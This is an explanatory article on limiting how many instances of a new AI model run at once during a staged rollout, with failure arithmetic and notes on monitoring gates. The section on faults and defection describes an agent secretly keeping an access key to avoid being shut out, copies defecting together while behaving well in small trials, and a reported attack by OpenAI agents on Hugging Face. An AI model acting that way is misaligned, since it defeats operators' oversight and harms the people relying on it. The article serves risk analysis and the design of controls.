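# Staged rollouts that limit how many instances of a new AI model run at once

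## What is limited in a staged rollout, and why copies of one model can fail together

A staged rollout releases a new version of a piece of software in steps, each larger than the last, with a decision between steps about whether to continue. Large software companies have worked this way for years because a test environment never quite matches the real service. Some defects get past the tests, and releasing to everyone at once would expose every user to them. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers who run large services, makes the same point and adds that, in Google's experience, most incidents begin with a push of new code or configuration.

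AI developers can release models in the same way. They can also be stricter and limit how many copies of a new model may run at once, raising the limit only as evidence of good behaviour builds up. The argument for this limit is that all the copies are the same model, so they may go wrong in the same way on the same day.

### Models and instances

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for applying them to text. Training, which sets the weights, is slow and expensive, but afterwards the developer can load the same weights onto as many suitable machines as it can pay for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, notes that running another copy of a model takes only computation, memory and energy, whereas each new human expert has to be educated.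 It also warns that the number of copies doesn't measure what they can get done, since useful work also depends on local information, tools and permissions.

A hosted model runs on machines belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and people reach it over the internet. For each conversation, those machines process the text, compute which fragment of a word is likely to come next, pick one, and repeat. Each conversation has its own text and its own stored record of what the machines have already computed about that text, but all conversations use the same weights. An *instance* is one running copy of a model working on one session or task. "Copy" is a slightly loose word here, because users don't each get a private set of weights.

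"Instance" can also mean a machine, which causes confusion. To discuss which part of an AI system, if any, could count as a mind, *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes the model itself, the physical instance (a processor running the model at a given time) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in a single conversation). A limit on simultaneous copies concerns virtual instances, which do not match processors one to one. One processor can handle many conversations in parallel, and successive replies in one conversation can be computed in New York, Texas and California. A service may also hand a conversation from one model to another partway through, in which case an instance of the first model stops and an instance of the second starts.

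The number of instances also doesn't match the number of people using the model, because one person can have several agents working at once, and each agent is an instance. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step.

### Canaries, percentages, access and ceilings

Four arrangements go by the name of a gradual release, and people often use the words for them interchangeably.

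A *canary* is the first small group of users, servers or instances to get the new version, which engineers watch for faults before anyone else gets it. Google defines canarying as releasing a change to part of a service for a limited time and then evaluating how it did. The evaluation is essential, and Google's engineers do it by comparing the canary with a control, the part of the service still on the old version. In their example, the new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of all traffic reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1%, and the engineers can still see the defect clearly if they count errors separately for each version.

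A *percentage rollout* sets the size of each stage as a share of users or traffic. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes internal tools that take a feature from 0% to 100% of users, usually by first releasing it to a limited group of 1% to 10%.

*Staged access* restricts who may use the new version. Google counts invitation systems and daily limits on sign-ups as a type of gradual rollout. AI companies similarly open products plan by plan and region by region, as OpenAI did with its Dots agent, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Staged access does not limit how much each admitted customer uses the new version, so a company with an invitation might run one session or fifty thousand.

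A *deployment ceiling*, or cap, is a fixed limit on how many instances of a version may run at once, regardless of who the users are or what share of the total they make up.

One release can combine all four of these, and a developer can drop any one without changing the others. For example, a developer might offer a new model only to paying customers in two countries (staged access), send it 5% of their requests (a percentage rollout), spend the first three days comparing its error rate with the old model's (a canary), and run no more than 10,000 instances of it at once (a ceiling).

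The closest thing to a ceiling in ordinary release tools is probably a step size set by the operator. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes rolling updates for hosted models, in which the customer chooses how many instances, or what percentage of capacity, to move at each step. But an "instance" in that document is a machine, which may carry many sessions. The steps also continue until the old fleet is fully replaced, unless an alarm goes off while the new one is under observation. The step size therefore controls how fast the change happens, whereas a ceiling limits how many copies of the model run at once until somebody decides to raise it.

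The gap between a percentage and a ceiling is easiest to see with a large service. In September 2026 OpenAI gave the number of people who use ChatGPT each week as 1.2 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report from a Russian business news agency. Five percent of that is

0.05 × 1,200,000,000 = 60,000,000 people.

Most release engineers would regard 5% as a cautious first step. The share is small, but it amounts to more people than live in most countries.

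Those 60 million people would not all use the model at the same moment. If, for illustration, each ran a session for half an hour a week, with sessions spread evenly over the week, that would make 30 million session-hours over 168 hours, or about 180,000 instances at once on average, and more at busy times. The number could be far higher with agents that work for hours unattended. It would also rise if the user base grew by a quarter or people started to leave longer tasks running, even if the rollout stayed at 5%. A ceiling of 10,000 instances would not change in either case.

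Measuring a stage as a percentage still makes sense for tracking failure rates. Google, for example, judges a service by the proportion of requests that fail. But percentages are poorly suited to limiting a total, such as how much damage a set of copies could do if they all failed at once.

### Why copies fail together

Engineers protect systems against breakdown largely by having spare machines that keep working when one fails. This protection depends on the machines failing separately. Under one classical scheme, Byzantine fault tolerance, a group of N machines can reach correct decisions despite f faulty members if N is at least 3f + 1, so four machines tolerate one faulty member and 301 tolerate a hundred. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way for several AI checkers to approve changes to computing infrastructure, warns that relying on this rule is unsafe when the members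 are language models from one family, because a single bias or weakness can cause the same error in all of them. Then f may be as large as N, and adding members does not help.

A *common-cause failure* is one in which a single cause makes many instances fail together. Over the years, chance failures scattered across a million sessions may produce as many errors on average as a common-cause failure of all million, but the common-cause failure produces far more errors on its worst day. Copies of one model are exposed to several kinds of common cause.

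The most obvious thing that instances of one model share is their weights. Two instances given the same question may word their replies differently or even disagree, because they pick each next fragment of text partly at random, but they have the same tendencies. If a coding model has picked up a wrong rule about leap years, it will write the error into payroll programs at many otherwise unrelated companies. A second instance reviewing the first one's work may also miss the error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about software security and cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson on N-version programming, the practice of having several people write the same program independently so that their mistakes will not coincide. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training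 make mistakes in the same hard places. Applying this finding to instances with the same weights is an inference, though a small one.

Copies of a model can also fail together because they share instructions. A business that uses a hosted model usually puts the same text in front of every conversation, telling the model what its job is and what it may do. If a shop means to let its support assistant refund up to 50 dollars without approval and somebody types 500, every session can overpay, even though nothing is wrong with the weights. These instructions can change between stages of a rollout, and an edit can reach every instance in a minute, even if the new model has spent weeks with a small group. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* treats a shared prompt template, or a shared collection of documents that the models consult, as grounds for presuming correlated failure until test data show otherwise.

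A fault can also lie unnoticed in every copy until a *trigger* (an input, a date, a piece of data or a situation) sets it off. If the trigger reaches one session today and another next month, the failures are spread out and engineers can deal with them. The dangerous triggers are those that reach every session at once, as a date can. Google's example from ordinary software is a phone app whose developer schedules update downloads for 2 a.m. to avoid disturbing users, so every phone contacts the server at that time. A false news report could be such a trigger for AI agents if a few thousand of them manage money and all read it within the same minute.

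*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that when language-model agents in financial markets received adversarial information, their participation raised tracking error (roughly, how far the market strays from its benchmark) to five to seven times its level with noise alone. The agents' errors were correlated, so they did not cancel out. The paper leaves open whether this happens in other fields. The same mechanism existed before language models. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb reacted together and briefly wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value.

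Copies of a model also share servers. A fault in one machine interrupts every conversation it is serving, including any agent halfway through moving files or making a payment. Overload can spread the failure further. Google describes a service that recorded debugging information whenever a request failed, which took more computing time than handling the request normally. As the service slowed down, more requests failed, so it did more recording, until it stopped altogether. Unlike the other sources of correlation, shared servers can also spread failures to the old version. Google warns that a bad new version can harm the old one it is being compared with when both depend on the same equipment. In that case, limiting instances of the new model does not confine failures to those instances.

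Using models from several companies seems to reduce the problem less than one would expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In the financial-markets study, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models anyway, because few organisations can afford to build the best ones. A cap on one version therefore does not cover some of the systems that might fail alongside it. These results also make it seem unlikely that instances with identical weights fail independently.

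### Faults and defection

The examples so far have all been faults, in which the model or something around it does its job badly. Defection is when a model acts against the people relying on it for its own gain. For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers might delete the wrong folder because it misread a date, which would be a fault. If it secretly stored a spare access key so that the company could not shut it out, that would be defection.

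A model can act for "its own gain" without having an inner life. Under interpretationism, one approach that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, a system has desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough, and that is sufficient here. Some cases fall between developer error and defection. Beckmann and Butlin also describe *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives a model a broadly malicious character that shows up in unrelated conversations. The cause is the developer's error in training, but the resulting behaviour can look much like defection, and every instance has it because it is in the weights.

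Both mistakes and deliberate defection can affect many copies at once. Instances can defect together without communicating, since the same weights in the same situation will tend to produce the same choice. A small trial is more reliable for finding mistakes than for finding a tendency to defect. A wrong rule about leap years does not depend on how many instances are running, so it will show up in a small group that handles enough dates. But a model that would defect when it stood to gain might behave well in a small stage because so few instances were running.

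A ceiling on running instances does not remove a shared cause of failure, such as an error in the weights, a false report in circulation, or a disposition produced by training. It lets the developer control how many instances are running when the cause takes effect, and the question is how much that limits the loss.

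## How a cap changes the worst loss

Suppose that a company runs 100,000 instances of a new model for one day, each on its own day-long task. Each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and each one that does costs somebody $1,000. On average ten instances fail, so the expected loss (the average over many such days) is

100,000 × 1/10,000 × $1,000 = $10,000.

The average daily loss is N·p·L, where N is the number of instances, p is the chance that any one of them fails on a given day, and L is the loss per failure. This average does not depend on whether the instances fail together. Ten failures every day give the same average as no failures for 27 years followed by one day on which all 100,000 instances fail. A company can budget for ten failures a day, but that one day would cost $100 million.

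### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers met this problem in the 1970s with the spare pumps and valves in reactors. The simplest way to quantify it is the beta-factor model, from Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). The model splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every component in the group at once. The fraction that affects the whole group is β (beta).

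Let a tenth of the failures in the example have a common cause, so that β = 0.1. Each instance then has a 0.9 × 1/10,000 chance of failing alone. On an average day nine of the 100,000 do so, at a cost of $9,000. There is also a 0.1 × 1/10,000 chance, or 1 in 100,000, that a common cause strikes. Then all the instances fail and the loss is $100 million, which adds $1,000 to the average day. The total is $10,000 again, because β cancels out:

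N·(1 − β)·p·L + β·p·N·L = N·p·L.

(This ignores the tiny chance that an instance would have failed for both reasons on the same day.)

So β doesn't change the average loss, but it determines how often the disaster happens. If every failure were separate, a day with 27 or more failures would happen less than once in 100,000 days and would cost about $27,000. With β = 0.1, a $100 million loss happens once in 100,000 days, and with β = 1, once in 10,000 days. If the company runs the model every day for a year, a daily chance of 1 in 100,000 grows to about 1 in 270.

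Now put a cap of 5,000 on the instances. A common cause can hit only the 5,000 that are running, and the loss is

5,000 × $1,000 = $5 million.

With a cap of C instances, the worst loss is C·L. The main advantage of a cap is that this loss does not depend on p or β, which a developer cannot know well for a newly finished model. A company that could pay out $20 million without going under, and is confident that L is $1,000, can set its cap at 20,000 instances and settle the probabilities later.

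β is hard to pin down even in industries with decades of records. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, examined what happens when engineers apply figures from nuclear plants to spacecraft. The plant databases do not record how often operators called on each component, so analysts have to estimate it. Analysts also use judgement to decide whether several failures close together in time had one cause. The estimates depend on whether a plant tests its components all at once or in turn. If those numbers travel badly from reactors to rockets, nobody should borrow them for language models.

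The beta-factor model is also crude, since it assumes that a common cause always makes every component in the group fail. Engineers use it because, as Stott and colleagues explain, it needs the least data of any model of its kind. A fuller method assigns a separate probability to each number of components that might fail together, which is manageable for three valves but not for 100,000 instances. Another method treats common causes as shocks that arrive at random, and assumes that each component then fails with some fixed probability. If that probability is one half, a shock to 100,000 instances would cost about $50 million and a shock to 5,000 about $2.5 million. C·L is still the most that the company can lose to one shock, though it would usually lose less.

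### The same work over more days

A company under a cap of 5,000 still has 100,000 tasks to do, and at 5,000 a day they take 20 days. Spreading the work out does not reduce the expected loss.

| | 100,000 instances for one day | 5,000 instances a day for 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance that a common cause strikes | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Loss each time it strikes | $100 million | $5 million |
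| Standard deviation of the total loss | about $316,000 | about $71,000 |

The capped company is 20 times as likely to have a bad day, but it loses a twentieth as much when it does. The standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically is from its average, falls by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20).

The second column is preferable only for those with limited money. A company with $30 million in reserve can pay its customers in full after a $5 million loss, but a $100 million loss would bankrupt it and leave them with most of the damage. An insurer also benefits, because it has to hold money against the worst case as well as the average one.

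In the table, each day's common cause is a new event, such as a false news report that every instance reads. Stopping after the first one therefore prevents almost no further loss, because a second within the same 20 days is very unlikely. The cap helps more against a fault that is in the weights from the start.

Suppose the 1 in 100,000 is the chance that the new model has a hidden defect that ruins every task. If the defect is there, a company that releases everything on one day loses $100 million. A company under the cap that never notices the defect loses the same amount, at $5 million a day for 20 days. If it notices at the end of the first day and withdraws the model, it loses only $5 million, which reduces the expected cost of shared faults from $1,000 to $50.

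The $9,000 from separate failures does not change, so the total expected loss falls only from $10,000 to $9,050. This reduction would be larger with a larger β. Each further day the defect goes unnoticed adds another $5 million, so a cap helps a developer much more if it watches each stage closely, with enough sessions and time to see the defect.

### Deposits against defection

A cap also changes how much money it would take to deter instances from deliberately misbehaving. A security deposit is money that one party hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement, as a tenant does with a landlord. It deters cheating if it is larger than the gain from cheating.

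Say that an agent handling purchases could divert $200 to an account of its choice. A deposit of a little over $200 would cover one such agent. For 100,000 unrelated agents, a pool that covers a few dozen thefts might do, since they would be unlikely to steal in the same hour. Copies of one model might well do that, for the reasons in the previous section, and the deposit has to match what they could gain together:

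100,000 × $200 = $20 million.

Under a cap of 5,000 instances, the deposit has to be at least $1 million. If C is the cap and g is the gain per instance, the minimum deposit D is C·g, which is proportional to the cap. The deposit has to be larger if defection might go unpunished. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone detects the theft and claims the deposit, and the thieves keep what they took even if caught, the company needs a deposit of $2 million. In general, D has to be at least C·g/q, where q is the chance of losing the deposit.

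The formula also gives the number of agents that a deposit can cover. A company that deposits $500,000, and is sure to lose it if its agents steal, can run up to 2,500 of these agents. To run more, it can add to the deposit or reduce g by limiting each agent to purchases of $50.

A deposit large enough to deter theft may be too small to compensate the victims. Stealing $200 worth of data can easily cause $1,000 in damage, and if every instance allowed under the cap did this, compensating the victims would take $5 million, the same C·L as before. For faults, only the $5 million matters, because an instance gains nothing from a mistake and loses nothing itself if the deposit is forfeited.

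If the developer pays the deposit, the developer has a reason to test and monitor the model. The deposit changes the model's own choices only if something in the model's training or situation makes it act to keep the deposit. Calculating the right size for the deposit doesn't establish whether that is the case.

### How often models make the same mistake

Measuring β for an AI service would require records of its failures and their causes. Researchers have mostly measured how often models give the same wrong answer to the same question, which is easier.

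In nuclear plants that test their components one at a time, when one fails, staff immediately test all the others to find out whether they share the problem. This procedure carries over well to language models and is easy to do, since anybody can put a question that one instance got wrong to a dozen fresh instances.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights general knowledge and science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers from the same model, with some randomness in the choice of words. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer.

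As the models got larger, errors that varied from one attempt to the next became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Shared errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. In the beta-factor model, this means that p fell while β rose.

In a made-up case, a better model cuts p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 while β rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected loss for 100,000 instances falls from $10,000 to $2,000, but the chance of losing $100 million stays at 1 in 100,000. A customer who looked only at the average error rate would see the fivefold improvement but not the unchanged risk of a $100 million loss.

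The experiment used short quiz questions and models that are now old. It counted an error as self-consistent only if it came up in all 15 attempts, so it probably understates how often instances fail together. But giving the wrong capital of a country is different from deleting a database, so instances that make the same quiz errors may not take the same harmful actions as agents.

One of the error-detection methods that Tan and colleagues tested draws several answers from the model and treats disagreement among them as a warning. On science questions put to an 8-billion-weight model, it scored 0.88 for errors that varied between answers and 0.46 for self-consistent errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that relies on disagreement between instances would miss the failures that a cap is meant to contain.

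Adding more checkers has a similar weakness. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, who study how AI agents and people can share the work of writing software, give a formula for the chance that K checkers all miss a defect:

ρ·p + (1 − ρ)·p^K.

Let p be the chance that one checker misses a defect, K the number of checkers, and ρ (rho) the chance that the checkers act as one. This structure is close to the beta-factor model. Prifti and colleagues take p = 0.2, K = 3 and ρ = 0.3 as realistic values. With these values, the three checkers miss about 6.6% of defects, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. A hundred checkers would still miss 6%, because ρ·p does not shrink as K grows. The 0.3 is an assumption, but for any ρ above zero, adding checkers cannot bring the miss rate below ρ·p. Review by other instances can make a common-cause failure less likely,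 but a cap is still needed to reduce the damage if one happens.

A company under a cap may send the rest of its work to a different model, so it also matters how often different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group it was 60% against 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

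Models can make the same mistake because some questions have one very tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* allowed for this. It compared 38 models (703 pairs) and ran each model five times on every question in ten test sets. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. Picking dissimilar models seems to remove about half of the shared error.

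*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how shared errors affect a vote among models. Nine models from seven families (lines of related models from one developer) judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli checked the verdicts against the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item.

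The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of φ (phi), the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

which for Kohli's nine comes to 2.18. However many judges join the panel, the number never rises above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Items that people also found hard explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, and 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items by difficulty more finely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got a somewhat better figure, 3.51 independent judges from a panel of ten, and found that changing the family, the style of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not get rid of the shared errors.

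Tan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-weight Qwen model repeated an error every time. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, though it seems to point the other way, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, with a short list of answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, and the other model could get the question right. Their measure is more relevant to somebody who wants a backup, and the result is encouraging.

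All of these experiments gave every model the same question, so they measure how similarly models respond to a common trigger but not how often one occurs. β depends on both. If 100,000 instances handle 100,000 unrelated tasks, a shared tendency to get one type of question wrong does little harm until many of them face that type of question on the same day. So a β of 0.1 may be far too high for agents that draft birthday messages and far too low for agents that all trade on the same news.

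In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged messages, so the count does not measure how many would have joined independently.

### Where the bound fails

C·L limits the total loss only if L limits the loss from a single instance. An instance that can refund customers up to $50 has a small L, but one that holds the password to the company's main bank account can empty it, and a cap of one would not prevent that. In a report for Apollo Research on how humans might lose control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade such events by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Neither has to increase with the number of instances. For example,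 a single agent can release a self-spreading program that keeps running after the agent has stopped. A developer can keep L small by giving a system only the permissions its task requires, as Stix and colleagues recommend. Limiting the total loss requires both these restricted permissions and a cap.

The example also assumed that each instance works on one task all day, but most sessions are shorter. If they last half an hour, a cap of 5,000 allows 240,000 sessions a day, and at $1,000 each, a fault that nobody notices until the evening could cost $240 million. A cap limits how many sessions fail at once, but the total loss also depends on how quickly sessions follow one another and how soon somebody stops them. A developer with short sessions should therefore limit the number per day as well.

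Many failures at once sometimes do far more harm than the same failures spread out. If one shop's ordering system goes down, its customers go next door, but if every shop in a city loses its system on the same morning, people go without food. If the loss grows with the square of the number of instances that fail, 5,000 failures do a four-hundredth of the harm of 100,000. The expected loss from running 5,000 instances for 20 days is then a twentieth of the expected loss from running 100,000 for one day. In such cases, spreading the work out lowers the expected loss even if nobody ever fixes the fault.

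For example, Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. One rejection does an applicant little harm, but rejection by every firm leaves that person without an interview. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of that gap is presumably fair, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere.

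In other cases the first few failures do all the damage. If every instance can see the same customer list and a common cause makes them publish it, the harm is complete once one instance has done so. A cap of 5,000 would not reduce that loss, and neither would a cap of 50. If the trigger could occur on any day, spreading the work over 20 days makes the loss more likely, because the list is exposed for longer.

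The company usually gives the other 95,000 tasks to the previous version, so the cap protects them only from faults that the previous version lacks. Developers often build a new model on an old one, and the two can be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of which appears to be the other with image processing added, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

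*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, a panel of any size with a correlation of 0.53 is equivalent to at most about 1.9 independent judges.

Suppose that half of the common causes that could bring down the new model would also bring down the old one. The chance of a day with a $100 million loss is then 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The cap halves the chance of the worst day but does not reduce the loss on that day. The old version may also have faults of its own, and with 95,000 instances running, one of those would cost $95 million. This risk may be acceptable because the old version has been in service for months and has probably already encountered the frequent triggers.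 That is much less reassuring for a rare trigger, such as a date that has not yet come.

A company could instead give the remaining work to another developer's model. The 9.6% that Tan and colleagues measured suggests that this would avoid many repeated errors, though the results for mixed panels show that the two models would still share some. The company would also have to maintain instructions and tools for two unrelated models. If it leaves the remaining work to people or doesn't do it, the cap limits the loss across the whole service as well as the loss from one version.

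## How a stage is sized, watched and reversed

The cap of 5,000 in the earlier example saved the company $95 million only because somebody noticed the defect at the end of the first day. Most of the work in a staged rollout goes into noticing faults that early. Engineers decide who gets the new version first, what to measure, and what result would stop the rollout. They wait for a set time, then widen the release or withdraw it. Companies that run large online services have published a lot about these steps, but nearly all of it is about ordinary software.

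### Choosing the first group

Google usually installs a new server program on a few machines in one datacentre, then on every machine there, then worldwide, and observes it for a period after each step. Microsoft uses more steps for Azure, its cloud service. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that watches Azure updates. An update goes through a staging environment, a canary and a pilot, then a lightly used region, a busier one, and finally the paired regions, one half at a time.

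This order limits early harm, but the first group also has to resemble later groups. One Azure update passed its pilot and then failed in a region in southern France, where it triggered a compatibility bug that another component had introduced. A larger pilot elsewhere would not have exposed the bug. Gandalf flagged the fault after it had affected three customer subscriptions.

AI developers often start with their own staff. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* describes how the company, which runs a platform for software developers, replaces the language model that suggests code. The team that builds the feature tries the new model first, because its members know the current model and can compare speed and correctness. The new model then goes to all staff, and then to customers, preferably a percentage at a time. Staff report problems quickly, but they presumably write a narrower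 range of programs than customers do.

The size of each stage can come from a tolerable loss. At LinkedIn, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, defined the risk of a stage as the relative change in some metric, times the share of users whom the feature affects, times the share of users who have it. If a feature cuts revenue by 4% among the quarter of users it affects, a 10% stage costs

0.04 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.1% of revenue.

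The people responsible for each metric set the most damage they would accept in a day, and the software picks the largest stage (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%) that stays under that limit. The formula uses minimum values for the shares of people affected, so a very harmful feature fails the test however few people it reaches.

*Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov) instead sets one loss budget for the whole release and a small probability of exceeding it. With a 5% tolerance spread over five stages, each stage is allowed about a 1% chance of exhausting the remaining budget. If results are good, the next stage can be larger. The method assumes that one user's outcome does not affect another's and that outcomes vary independently, so losses over many users come out close to their average. A common-cause failure breaks the second assumption, so a developer guarding against one still has to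 size the stage by dividing the budget by the worst loss per instance.

### Setting the gate

A *gate* is the test that a stage must pass before the rollout widens. Google advises engineers to rank possible measures by how directly they show harm to users, and to use no more than about a dozen. Failed requests and slow replies are good measures, but processor load is a poor one because it can rise without harming anyone, and operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary. Google prefers unmistakable signals such as crashes in the smallest stage, and adds subtler ones as the group grows. According to Spotify, a canary of about 1% can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but is too small to show subtle changes.

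Engineers have to compare the new version with the old one over the same hours. If they replace the whole service on a Monday and compare it with the day before, they are partly comparing a working day with a weekend. If they judge a 30-minute canary by the errors in the past hour, it can fail because of errors that happened before it started.

Some tools combine the comparisons into a score. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation for the widely used release tool Spinnaker, suggests starting with thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, then adjusting both by experiment.

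An update can also harm some users without changing the average. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives the example of the delay between pressing play on Netflix and the start of the film. The average delay can stay the same while a few viewers wait far longer, and those tend to be people with slow connections who were already close to giving up. The paper therefore compares the whole distribution of delays.

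Repeating a standard statistical test as data comes in raises its false-alarm rate. If engineers run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of five equal batches of data and stop at the first alarm, they will stop a harmless update about 14% of the time. Netflix developers repeated such tests to try to catch faults early. The replacement test keeps its false-alarm rate however often engineers check the results, and a second rule ends it once any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without that rule, the test of a harmless update could run indefinitely.

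Azure has the best published record of a gate at work. It runs more than 300 rollouts a day, so engineers must first work out which one caused a given fault. Azure's Gandalf system looks for faults that occur far more often than forecast from the past 30 days. Each such fault counts as a vote to blame updates that reached the machine before it and a veto on blaming those that arrived later. Gandalf then checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that have the suspect update.

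Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that run customers' work, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they reached production. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may still have got through.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two were false, and it missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report 99.8% recall, but recall normally means the share of real faults caught, which here is 37 out of 39, or about 95%. They seem to have also counted the harmless updates that Gandalf correctly let through.

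Even a good gate prevents only some of a service's incidents. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

### What a stage can detect in a given number of sessions

*Bake time* is how long engineers hold and watch a stage before starting the next. Spotify says a canary usually lasts a few hours to a day. At LinkedIn, stages lasted about six days on average. According to AWS's *Use rolling deployments*, which covers hosted models, a customer moves 5% to 50% of the machines at a time, and the whole deployment can last at most eight hours. Batches of 5% therefore get at most 24 minutes each on average.

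Whether 24 minutes is enough depends on the fault. Li and colleagues say that most catastrophic problems on Azure appear within an hour of an update. But one network update made machines crash 24 to 72 hours later, because an upgrade script had skipped one type of hardware. Google says a stage should last at least as long as one unit of work. If an agent spends ten hours on a job, the stage therefore needs to last more than ten hours for engineers to see a job finish.

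For faults that strike sessions separately, the number of sessions matters more than the hours. If each session fails with probability f, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n sessions is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 in 10,000 sessions fails, a stage needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The same formula limits the likely failure rate when a stage has no failures. The chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − f)^n, where f is the failure rate. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, so 30,000 clean sessions suggest, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. That may still be too high, since a service with a million sessions a day could have up to about 100 failures a day.

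A developer can run part of this test before release. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave language models the same prompts many times and counted the replies that were unsafe or incoherent. Models that scored similarly after a few tries per prompt could fail at quite different rates after many tries. Broadwater treated the replies as independent and warned that the estimates may be too optimistic if the replies are not independent.

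In a live stage, the sessions usually have something in common, such as a customer, a set of instructions or the day's news. If ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes of two sessions, n sessions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones, the same formula that turned Kohli's nine judges into about two. With ρ = 0.01, which looks negligible, 10,000 sessions are worth about 99. As a rough guide, 10,000 clean sessions would then put the fault rate below about 3%, when independent sessions would have put it below 0.03%.

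A stage gives more information when it is spread over many customers, because sessions from the same customer tend to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.01 and sessions from different customers are independent, 10,000 sessions from one customer give as much information as about 99 independent sessions, while ten sessions from each of 1,000 customers give as much as about 9,200. A developer who gives the whole first stage to one large, friendly client learns very little about other customers.

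### Triggers that only time will reveal

Some triggers affect every instance at once, so running more instances adds no evidence about them. Suppose an event happens on average one day in 100 and makes every instance running that day fail. On the other 99 days, 10,000 instances work correctly and provide no more evidence of the fault than ten would. If the event happens each day with probability r, the chance of seeing it within T days is 1 − (1 − r)^T, the same formula as before with days in place of sessions. A 95% chance of seeing an event that happens on average one day in 100 therefore requires about 300 days of watching.

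| Time watched | Trigger once in 10 days | Once in 100 days | Once in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 7 days | 52% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 30 days | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 days | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

The table gives the chance of seeing the trigger at least once. The eight hours that AWS allows for a deployment are almost useless for catching triggers that occur less than once a day. A week at each stage, which is slow for ordinary software, does little better against a trigger that occurs three or four times a year.

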